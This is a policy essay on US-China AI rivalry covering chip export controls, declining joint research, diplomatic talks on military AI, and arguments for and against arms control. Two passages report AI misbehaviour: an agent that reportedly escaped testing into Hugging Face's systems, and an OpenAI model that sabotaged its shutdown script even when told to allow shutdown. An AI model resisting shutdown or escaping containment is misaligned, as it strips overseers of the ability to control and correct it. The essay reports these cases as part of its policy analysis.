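DeepSeek had H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), it also had a cluster of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, from before there were any controls. The Brookings article on the H20 credits that chip with DeepSeek's breakthrough, which conflicts with the other accounts. The H20 seems to have mattered more afterward, when Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy it to run DeepSeek's models in their own data centers.

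This led to two arguments against the controls. The modest one is that they had failed to keep a Chinese company from building an excellent model. The bolder one, made in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, is that they may have been speeding up Chinese AI. The Diplomat (2025) explains how that could happen. With unlimited chips, Chinese companies might have copied the American approach of spending enormous sums on hardware, but the shortage forced them to learn to get more out of weaker chips.

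Scarcity probably made DeepSeek's engineers more inventive, but it is unlikely to have left the company better off. DeepSeek could have applied the same methods to better chips and gone further. American developers could also adopt any methods it published, and they had more chips to use them on.

Supporters of the controls replied that DeepSeek had exploited mistakes in the rules. RAND lists several, including the sale of chips that nearly matched American ones, smuggling, poor oversight of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and slow updates that gave Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Allen's CSIS paper, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, credits DeepSeek with real technical breakthroughs but also blames the controls' early failures. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* adds that the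 controls took full effect only in October 2023, and that they are meant more to limit China's total computing power for training AI than to block any one project.

All of this is reasonable, and Werner had predicted most of it. Supporters of the controls see the H800 as a mistake that officials corrected, but Werner would say that officials always make this kind of mistake. The Foundation for American Innovation's point about total computing power offers a fairer test of the controls than one famous model does, but it also gives supporters an excuse for any Chinese success. If a shortage of chips matters as much as they think, its effects should be visible by now.

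### Results by late 2026

The chip controls have worked to some extent. Allen thought they could work if Washington prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC from offering a viable substitute for Nvidia's chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick estimated that Huawei would make only about 200,000 AI chips in 2025, whereas China legally imported roughly a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024. Both figures come from the Washington Examiner's *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance*, an opinion piece by a retired Air Force officer. Lutnick had a policy to defend, the figures are for different years, and a count of chips doesn't measure how powerful each one is. Huawei has also had another year to expand. Still, a fivefold difference is too large to be explained entirely by bias in Lutnick's estimate.

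Chinese developers' behavior is better evidence. They would have had little reason to rent Nvidia chips abroad if Huawei could supply enough good ones at home. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). The new rule is too recent for anyone to have checked this forecast, but it suggests that people close to Moonshot think the chips matter a great deal.

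The controls probably slow China, but they haven't stopped it. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest public American models by some months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on one independent index on December 3, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap is probably wider. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that hardware controls alone will not keep China from developing advanced AI further.

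Nobody knows how much of the gap is due to the controls. American companies might have led without them, since they also had more money and an earlier start. Or China might have caught up by now if it could have bought as many H100s as it wanted.

Whether a delay of some months is worthwhile depends largely on how close the world is to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* describes the argument that superintelligence would be hard to copy quickly, in which case a short lead could matter enormously and Washington should tighten the controls as far as it can enforce them. If AI levels off instead, China will have time to catch up whatever Washington does, and the controls will have driven American companies' customers to Chinese chipmakers.

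AI capabilities have not leveled off in 2026, which strengthens the case for controls. Continued progress also makes the hostility Werner warns about more dangerous, because a government that thinks its rival is months from a decisive advantage has a reason to act first.

The commercial costs are hard to measure. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that losing the entire Chinese market would cost American companies $83 billion in annual sales and 124,000 jobs, but the controls have not come close to causing that. Another estimate puts the annual loss to American makers of chip manufacturing equipment at $1.4 billion to $5.2 billion.

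Werner (2026), in *An Opening for a New US–China Economic Relationship*, argues that companies shut out of China lose revenue that would have paid for their next innovations, as well as contact with Chinese competitors that have pulled ahead. He makes a good case for batteries, robots and cars, the industries he has in mind. He points out that Japan and South Korea are letting in Chinese electric cars gradually so that their own carmakers have to improve. The revenue argument fits AI chips less well, because as long as other customers want every advanced chip Nvidia can produce, a chip it cannot sell in China goes to someone else.

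### The fall in joint research

Chip controls began on a specific date, but scientific separation has been more gradual. In two Quincy Institute publications, Denis Simon and Caroline Wagner, who studies how scientists work together across borders, try to measure this separation and propose what to do about it. For *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (2025), they used databases of published research to count papers with authors in both countries.

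The number of joint US–China papers grew by more than 10 percent a year from 2005 to 2017. According to the National Science Foundation's figures, it peaked at about 55,000 in 2017 and fell to about 45,000 by 2022. A database from the company Clarivate shows a similar fall of nearly 20 percent between 2017 and 2024. Simon and Wagner found no general decline in American collaboration with foreigners. Over the same years, joint papers with the European Union rose by 21 percent, those with Japan held steady and those with India nearly doubled.

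Simon and Wagner also compared research topics over ten years using Scopus, the database the National Science Foundation uses for its publication figures. Joint work on genetic associations and epidemiology grew by 78 percent, while joint work on advanced neural network applications, the technology behind modern AI, fell by 54 percent. They conclude that the two countries are deliberately separating in strategic fields while still cooperating in safer ones.

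The overall decline is well documented, but this explanation is less certain. Joint papers on water treatment and urban transport, which have no obvious military use, fell by almost half. Simon and Wagner suggest that Chinese industrial policy influenced what Chinese researchers chose to work on, which would mean that Beijing caused part of the decline. Researchers also drop old topics for new ones, so the figures for single topics should be compared with those of other countries, as Simon and Wagner did for the total.

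Their dates also fit together poorly. They link the turn to the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018. But they also say papers can take years to appear, so some of the scientists behind the missing papers of 2018 and 2019 would have stopped working together before the campaign started.

Scientific separation does not seem to have slowed Chinese science. China produced 27 percent of the world's scientific articles in 2024, far more than the United States did. A 2023 analysis in Nature found that China had also overtaken the United States in the most highly cited 1 percent of papers. That lead is somewhat overstated, since about 57 percent of citations to Chinese papers come from within China, against 37 percent for American papers. Simon and Wagner fear that Americans are now losing track of what Chinese laboratories are doing. Chinese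 scientists can still read American journals, but they publish more of their own work in Chinese journals, mostly in Chinese.

That is a real loss, but paper counts cannot measure what Washington gained. Officials discourage joint research to keep useful knowledge from the Chinese military, and there is no record of what a project that never happened would have revealed.

### Smart openness

Simon and Wagner's remedy is "smart openness", a system that would tell American scientists in advance which work with China is acceptable. They would build it on the US–China science agreement, which the two governments signed in 1979 and renewed in December 2024 with new terms on reciprocity, data security and settling disputes. Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, propose categories for judging which work is acceptable. They complain that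 researchers now have to guess what is allowed and can suffer badly if they guess wrong.

Their system rates a field of research on what kind of harm it could do, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A field is green, and fully open, if the risk is low on all three counts. It is yellow if one is elevated, and red if two are high or if the worst outcome would be catastrophic, however unlikely. Scientific societies would set up expert panels to decide the details, universities would register yellow projects, and a standing panel would review the categories every year.

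AI starts out red, but Wagner and Simon mark it as a "boundary" field, meaning that experts should divide it up. Autonomous targeting would stay red, computer vision would probably become yellow, and theoretical machine learning and natural language processing might be yellow or even green. The suggested rating for natural language processing looks odd in 2026, because the field includes the large language models that the two countries are competing over.

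The yellow category has a more basic problem. Wagner and Simon say the United States should seek out research partners in fields where China leads, yet in one place they define yellow as collaboration with allies only. Under that definition, moving computer vision from red to yellow would let Americans work with British scientists but not Chinese ones. Elsewhere they allow case-by-case decisions about yellow projects, which would suit their purpose much better. They admit they haven't settled who counts as an ally, and they offer the scheme as a draft for discussion.

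The draft is also more cautious than Werner's criticism of chip controls might suggest. Wagner and Simon would keep research on the most advanced chips and the machines that print them in the red category, and they note that existing export controls already set roughly the same boundary.

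## The case for US–China talks on AI and military risk

Chip controls may keep Chinese AI some months behind, but they won't keep it out of China's armed forces. Writers at the Quincy Institute therefore want the two governments to talk about how to stop an accident or a misreading from turning into a war. These risk-reduction talks don't require the countries to become partners. Some of the writers also want limits on the weapons themselves, though such limits are much harder to agree on and check.

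### What Quincy writers fear and want

Armed forces hope that AI will shorten the "kill chain", the steps between noticing a threat and destroying it. *The Pentagon is flirting with the dark side of AI*, which Responsible Statecraft published in 2024, argues that this "could easily enable deadly escalations by accident or design". A fast process doesn't give people time to notice that a sensor was wrong, and it gives the other side a reason to hurry.

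The article's main example is Lavender, an Israeli program that marked suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as bombing targets. Drawing on an investigation by +972 Magazine, the article says the army used Lavender to attack more targets in less time, and dropped unguided bombs on junior suspects to save expensive ones. This is horrifying, but officers chose to do it. It is also weak evidence of how two nuclear powers might escalate, because Israel's enemy in Gaza could not retaliate with comparable force. The article's other example is more relevant. In 2023 the Pentagon promised to field large numbers of new systems by late 2025, possibly including drone swarms meant to overwhelm Chinese defenses.

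The magazine calls for more openness about new weapons and for Washington to consider a ban on robotic ones. Two of the institute's staff, Abou-Elias and Hartung, make a similar argument in *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, warning that rushing new technology to the battlefield will produce "a more dangerous, less stable world".

*Why the US and China Should Work Together on AI*, an article by Hadley Spadaccini in the magazine Inkstick, comes closest to a position on nuclear weapons. Spadaccini was an intern in the institute's East Asia program when she wrote it, so it is weak evidence of the institute's view. She reports that in Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts, both sides had generally accepted three principles: AI should have human oversight, conform to international law, and not control the use of nuclear weapons. Biden and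 Xi endorsed a version of the nuclear principle months later.

Her wider argument is inconsistent. She plays down the theft of American AI because Chinese companies cannot easily get the chips to train it, but she also asks Washington to abandon restrictions on technologies relevant to AI, which would include those chips.

Jake Werner made the general case for cooperation in a 2025 interview with China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Dang (2025), in *Quincy researcher*, quotes him saying it is "very important" that the two countries work together on AI's potential problems, and reports that he wants a global framework to reduce threats to humanity and to jobs. The short article doesn't mention weapons. China Daily has its own reasons to quote an American who thinks the United States should make more room for Chinese technology, though Werner makes that argument at home too.

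At the Quincy Institute's panel in May 2026, Denis Simon called military applications "the big area" for talks. He doubted that the US and China would ever develop AI together, but wanted them to manage its uses to avoid "a kind of Dr Frankenstein outcome". Some Chinese people had told him that it might take "a small problem" to bring the governments together.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed the technology's risks and how the world might govern it (Sun 2026, *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*). Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and their statement affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Saltini and Pan 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). That sentence took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according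 to CNAS (2026), a defense think tank in Washington.

Little happened for the next eighteen months. China raised AI when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS reports that they did not discuss it in depth and that no talks followed. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Scott Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that there would never be a good time for AI diplomacy, but that 2026 was "a much better time than 2024".

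*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in Beijing to start an official AI dialogue. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University. At first only China announced the dialogue, and it gave no date. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that Washington had issued no similar statement.

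Washington committed to talks in September, during Xi's state visit. The White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, that would meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

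Jeffrey Prescott of Carnegie wrote in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (2026) that people might remember the summit as "a fatal blunder" at which both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action. That seems too harsh, since the meeting produced a channel. A week earlier, Gewirtz and Sheehan had observed in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down" but still had plenty to talk about. A channel is roughly what one should expect from governments in that position.

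The most ambitious promise came from Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying the promise first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A single drone strike might fall under the first description but not the second.

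Xi's own remarks were more general in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which reports that he called for coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

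At a panel just before the Beijing summit, Quincy's scholars described what they hoped the two governments would do. Werner complained that the governments had prepared very little. He wanted regular lower-level talks to work out agreements for the leaders to sign, and said the first Trump administration had dismantled a robust network of such talks. Michael Swaine, discussing Taiwan, said it would be significant if the two sides got serious about crisis communication. Simon wanted them to begin a process on military AI.

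2026 went fairly well measured against those hopes. The governments now have a dialogue, a channel and, at least by Bessent's account, a shared position on military AI. They haven't yet published the kind of detail that Werner thought good preparation would produce. Simon's "small problem" may also have occurred. Xiao describes an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open-source Chinese model helped contain it.

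### The 2024 statement as an example

The Lima statement, which is not legally binding, commits each country to having a person decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* dismisses it as "low-hanging fruit", since leaders were never likely to hand that decision to a machine. This is probably true. The statement may still be useful if, years from now, an official can cite it against a general who wants to automate a response.

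A promise to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to a person doesn't cover nearly everything that happens before the decision. Suppose satellites detect heat from what may be missiles. One program classifies the heat as an attack, another ranks the possible responses, and the president has ten minutes to pick one. The country has kept its promise because a person made the decision, but software supplied almost everything that person knew about the situation. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describes AI as already starting to enter nuclear command and early warning, and asks whether better decision support lowers the risk or just makes escalation faster.

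The Lima agreement also leaves unclear what happens after the decision to launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired American general John Shanahan (2025) describes a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of a launch. He cites the agreement as evidence, but the agreed sentence covers only the decision.

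The sentence also doesn't cover conventional military systems that could threaten nuclear weapons, such as software that helps an air force find mobile missile launchers. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, count AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons among the nuclear risks. They also examine how AI affects second-strike credibility, a country's ability to convince others that it could retaliate after being attacked. A government that doubts its missiles would survive an attack has a reason to fire them sooner or to automate the response.

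Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, partly because AI could be useful there. He would instead break weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps and look for red lines at particular ones. He would also ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle. Britain and France had already joined the United States in a similar pledge, as Saltini and Pan point out, so only Russia's agreement would make a difference.

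Checking compliance is a much bigger problem. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a person or a program gives the launch order. An inspector would have to read the launch procedures and the software. Neither government would hand these over, because an enemy could use them to disrupt the system. Engineers could also change the software after the inspection. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) lists the difficulty of verifying international commitments as one of five principles for using AI in this field.

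The two militaries could use weaker checks, such as explaining their procedures to each other, answering questions about exercises and reporting malfunctions through the new channel. A government could evade all of these by lying, so the promise would hold only if both sides wanted to keep it anyway.

### When talks are enough

A simple example shows how much depends on what each side wants. In it, the United States and China each choose whether to hold back on some military use of AI or race ahead with it. The illustrative numbers below run from 1 for a country's worst outcome to 4 for its best, with the American result first.

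| What they do | If each prefers mutual restraint to a lead | If each prefers a lead to mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Only China races | 1, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Only the United States races | 3, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

If both countries prefer mutual restraint, each should do whatever it expects the other to do. When China holds back, the United States gets 4 by holding back too and 3 by racing. When China races, the United States gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China holding back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. Talks can be enough here because they only need to make each side more confident that the other will hold back.

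If both countries prefer a lead to mutual restraint, confidence that the other will hold back doesn't help. The United States gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 by racing when China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 by racing when China races. It does better by racing in either case, and so does China. Both end up with 2, although both would rather have 3. Even if they promised restraint in good faith, each would still do better by breaking the promise.

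Verification can change that. Suppose each side will start racing if it catches the other cheating, which leaves the cheater with 2. If *d* is the chance of getting caught, cheating is worth 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 4 − 2*d*, while honesty is worth 3. Honesty is the better choice once *d* is above one half. That threshold depends on the invented numbers, but whatever the numbers, inspectors must catch cheating often enough, and early enough that the cheater hasn't already won the lead.

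Washington cannot tell which column describes Beijing, and even a government that wanted a lead would claim to want restraint. Werner describes China as mainly defensive, which puts it in the middle column, but his critics would put it in the right column.

The answer may also depend on the weapon. A leader who gives a machine the power to launch nuclear missiles gains very little and could lose everything, so the Lima promise probably belongs in the middle column whatever Beijing's ambitions are. Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator, seem to fit better in the right column. A drone that can pick its own targets keeps fighting when an enemy jams its radio link, unlike a drone that needs permission, and the two may look identical from the outside. The promise Bessent described in Shenzhen therefore covers far more than the Lima statement, gives each side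 more reason to cheat, and is no easier to check. A ban on robotic weapons would have the same problems.

### The case against AI arms control

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States and China want incompatible world orders, and that an agreement about technology cannot settle their political conflict. The National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank, published the paper in July.

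Skeptics of an agreement expect Beijing to use it to gain time. In their view, American companies would obey the terms because courts would enforce them, while Communist Party officials would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. China also trails in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other countries knew about and did not punish, and to the Soviet Union's record of breaking arms control treaties. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) summarizes a similar argument by an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, who thought that Beijing's priorities on AI came mainly from fear of falling further behind.

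But an AI limit that both sides obeyed would tend to preserve the American lead. China would gain from it only by cheating, so much of this objection depends on whether the United States could detect violations. The 2026 talks also haven't clearly given Beijing more time. The Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to overseas chips three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

Xiao's article suggests that the governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. If dialogues were frequent enough, this courtesy would leave Washington no good time to impose any, and talks could become a delaying tactic. Washington can avoid this by refusing to make concessions on chip rules in exchange for meetings.

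Dodge and Hochberg's second argument is that nobody can verify limits on AI. They say arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in it. They add that nobody can inspect or cap computing time, model weights (a model's trained parameters) or engineering talent. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, but that is no reason to reject it.

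Smuggling and cloud access, which Dodge and Hochberg cite as proof that nobody could enforce an arms control agreement, also weaken the policy they prefer. They would deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing, and they think strict controls could preserve the American advantage for close to ten years. But to deny China chips, Washington has to know where the chips are, and that knowledge would also help it monitor a cap on computing power.

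They are still right about the hardest part, which is checking what the chips in a data center are computing. Even a complete count of the chips wouldn't show that. If both governments let them in, inspectors might be able to check a limit on the size of data centers, but not a ban on a particular military use.

Their third argument is that an American lead is the best protection. They want "technical overmatch and escalation dominance", meaning that the United States could prevail at every level of a conflict, so an enemy would gain nothing by escalating. After Shenzhen, Bessent similarly called the lead of American laboratories the best defense against cyberattacks that use dangerous Chinese models. The argument is strong for deliberate attacks, because Chinese leaders are less likely to invade Taiwan if they expect to lose.

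An American lead does much less to prevent accidents. Xiao warns that a false alarm or an unintended AI cyberattack could look deliberate, and that a distrustful government might have little time to tell the difference. American superiority could increase this danger, because the weaker side has more to fear from waiting to respond.

Some of the evidence Dodge and Hochberg cite undercuts their own conclusion. In a test by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still got around the script in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg infer that controlling the spread of such capabilities is "incredibly important", yet they want the United States to go "as quickly as possible". Export controls might keep China from getting dangerous models, but they don't prevent an American model from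 behaving this way.

Most of these objections concern limits on AI, which a crisis channel would not impose. CNAS argues that the two militaries could take steps against accidents "without putting unrealistic constraints on military-technological innovation". The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 while they had nuclear missiles aimed at each other.

A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Xiao proposes starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, and notes that governments have the authority to act in a crisis but most of the people who understand advanced AI work for companies and universities. An official who answers a call during an AI incident may have to consult a laboratory before responding.
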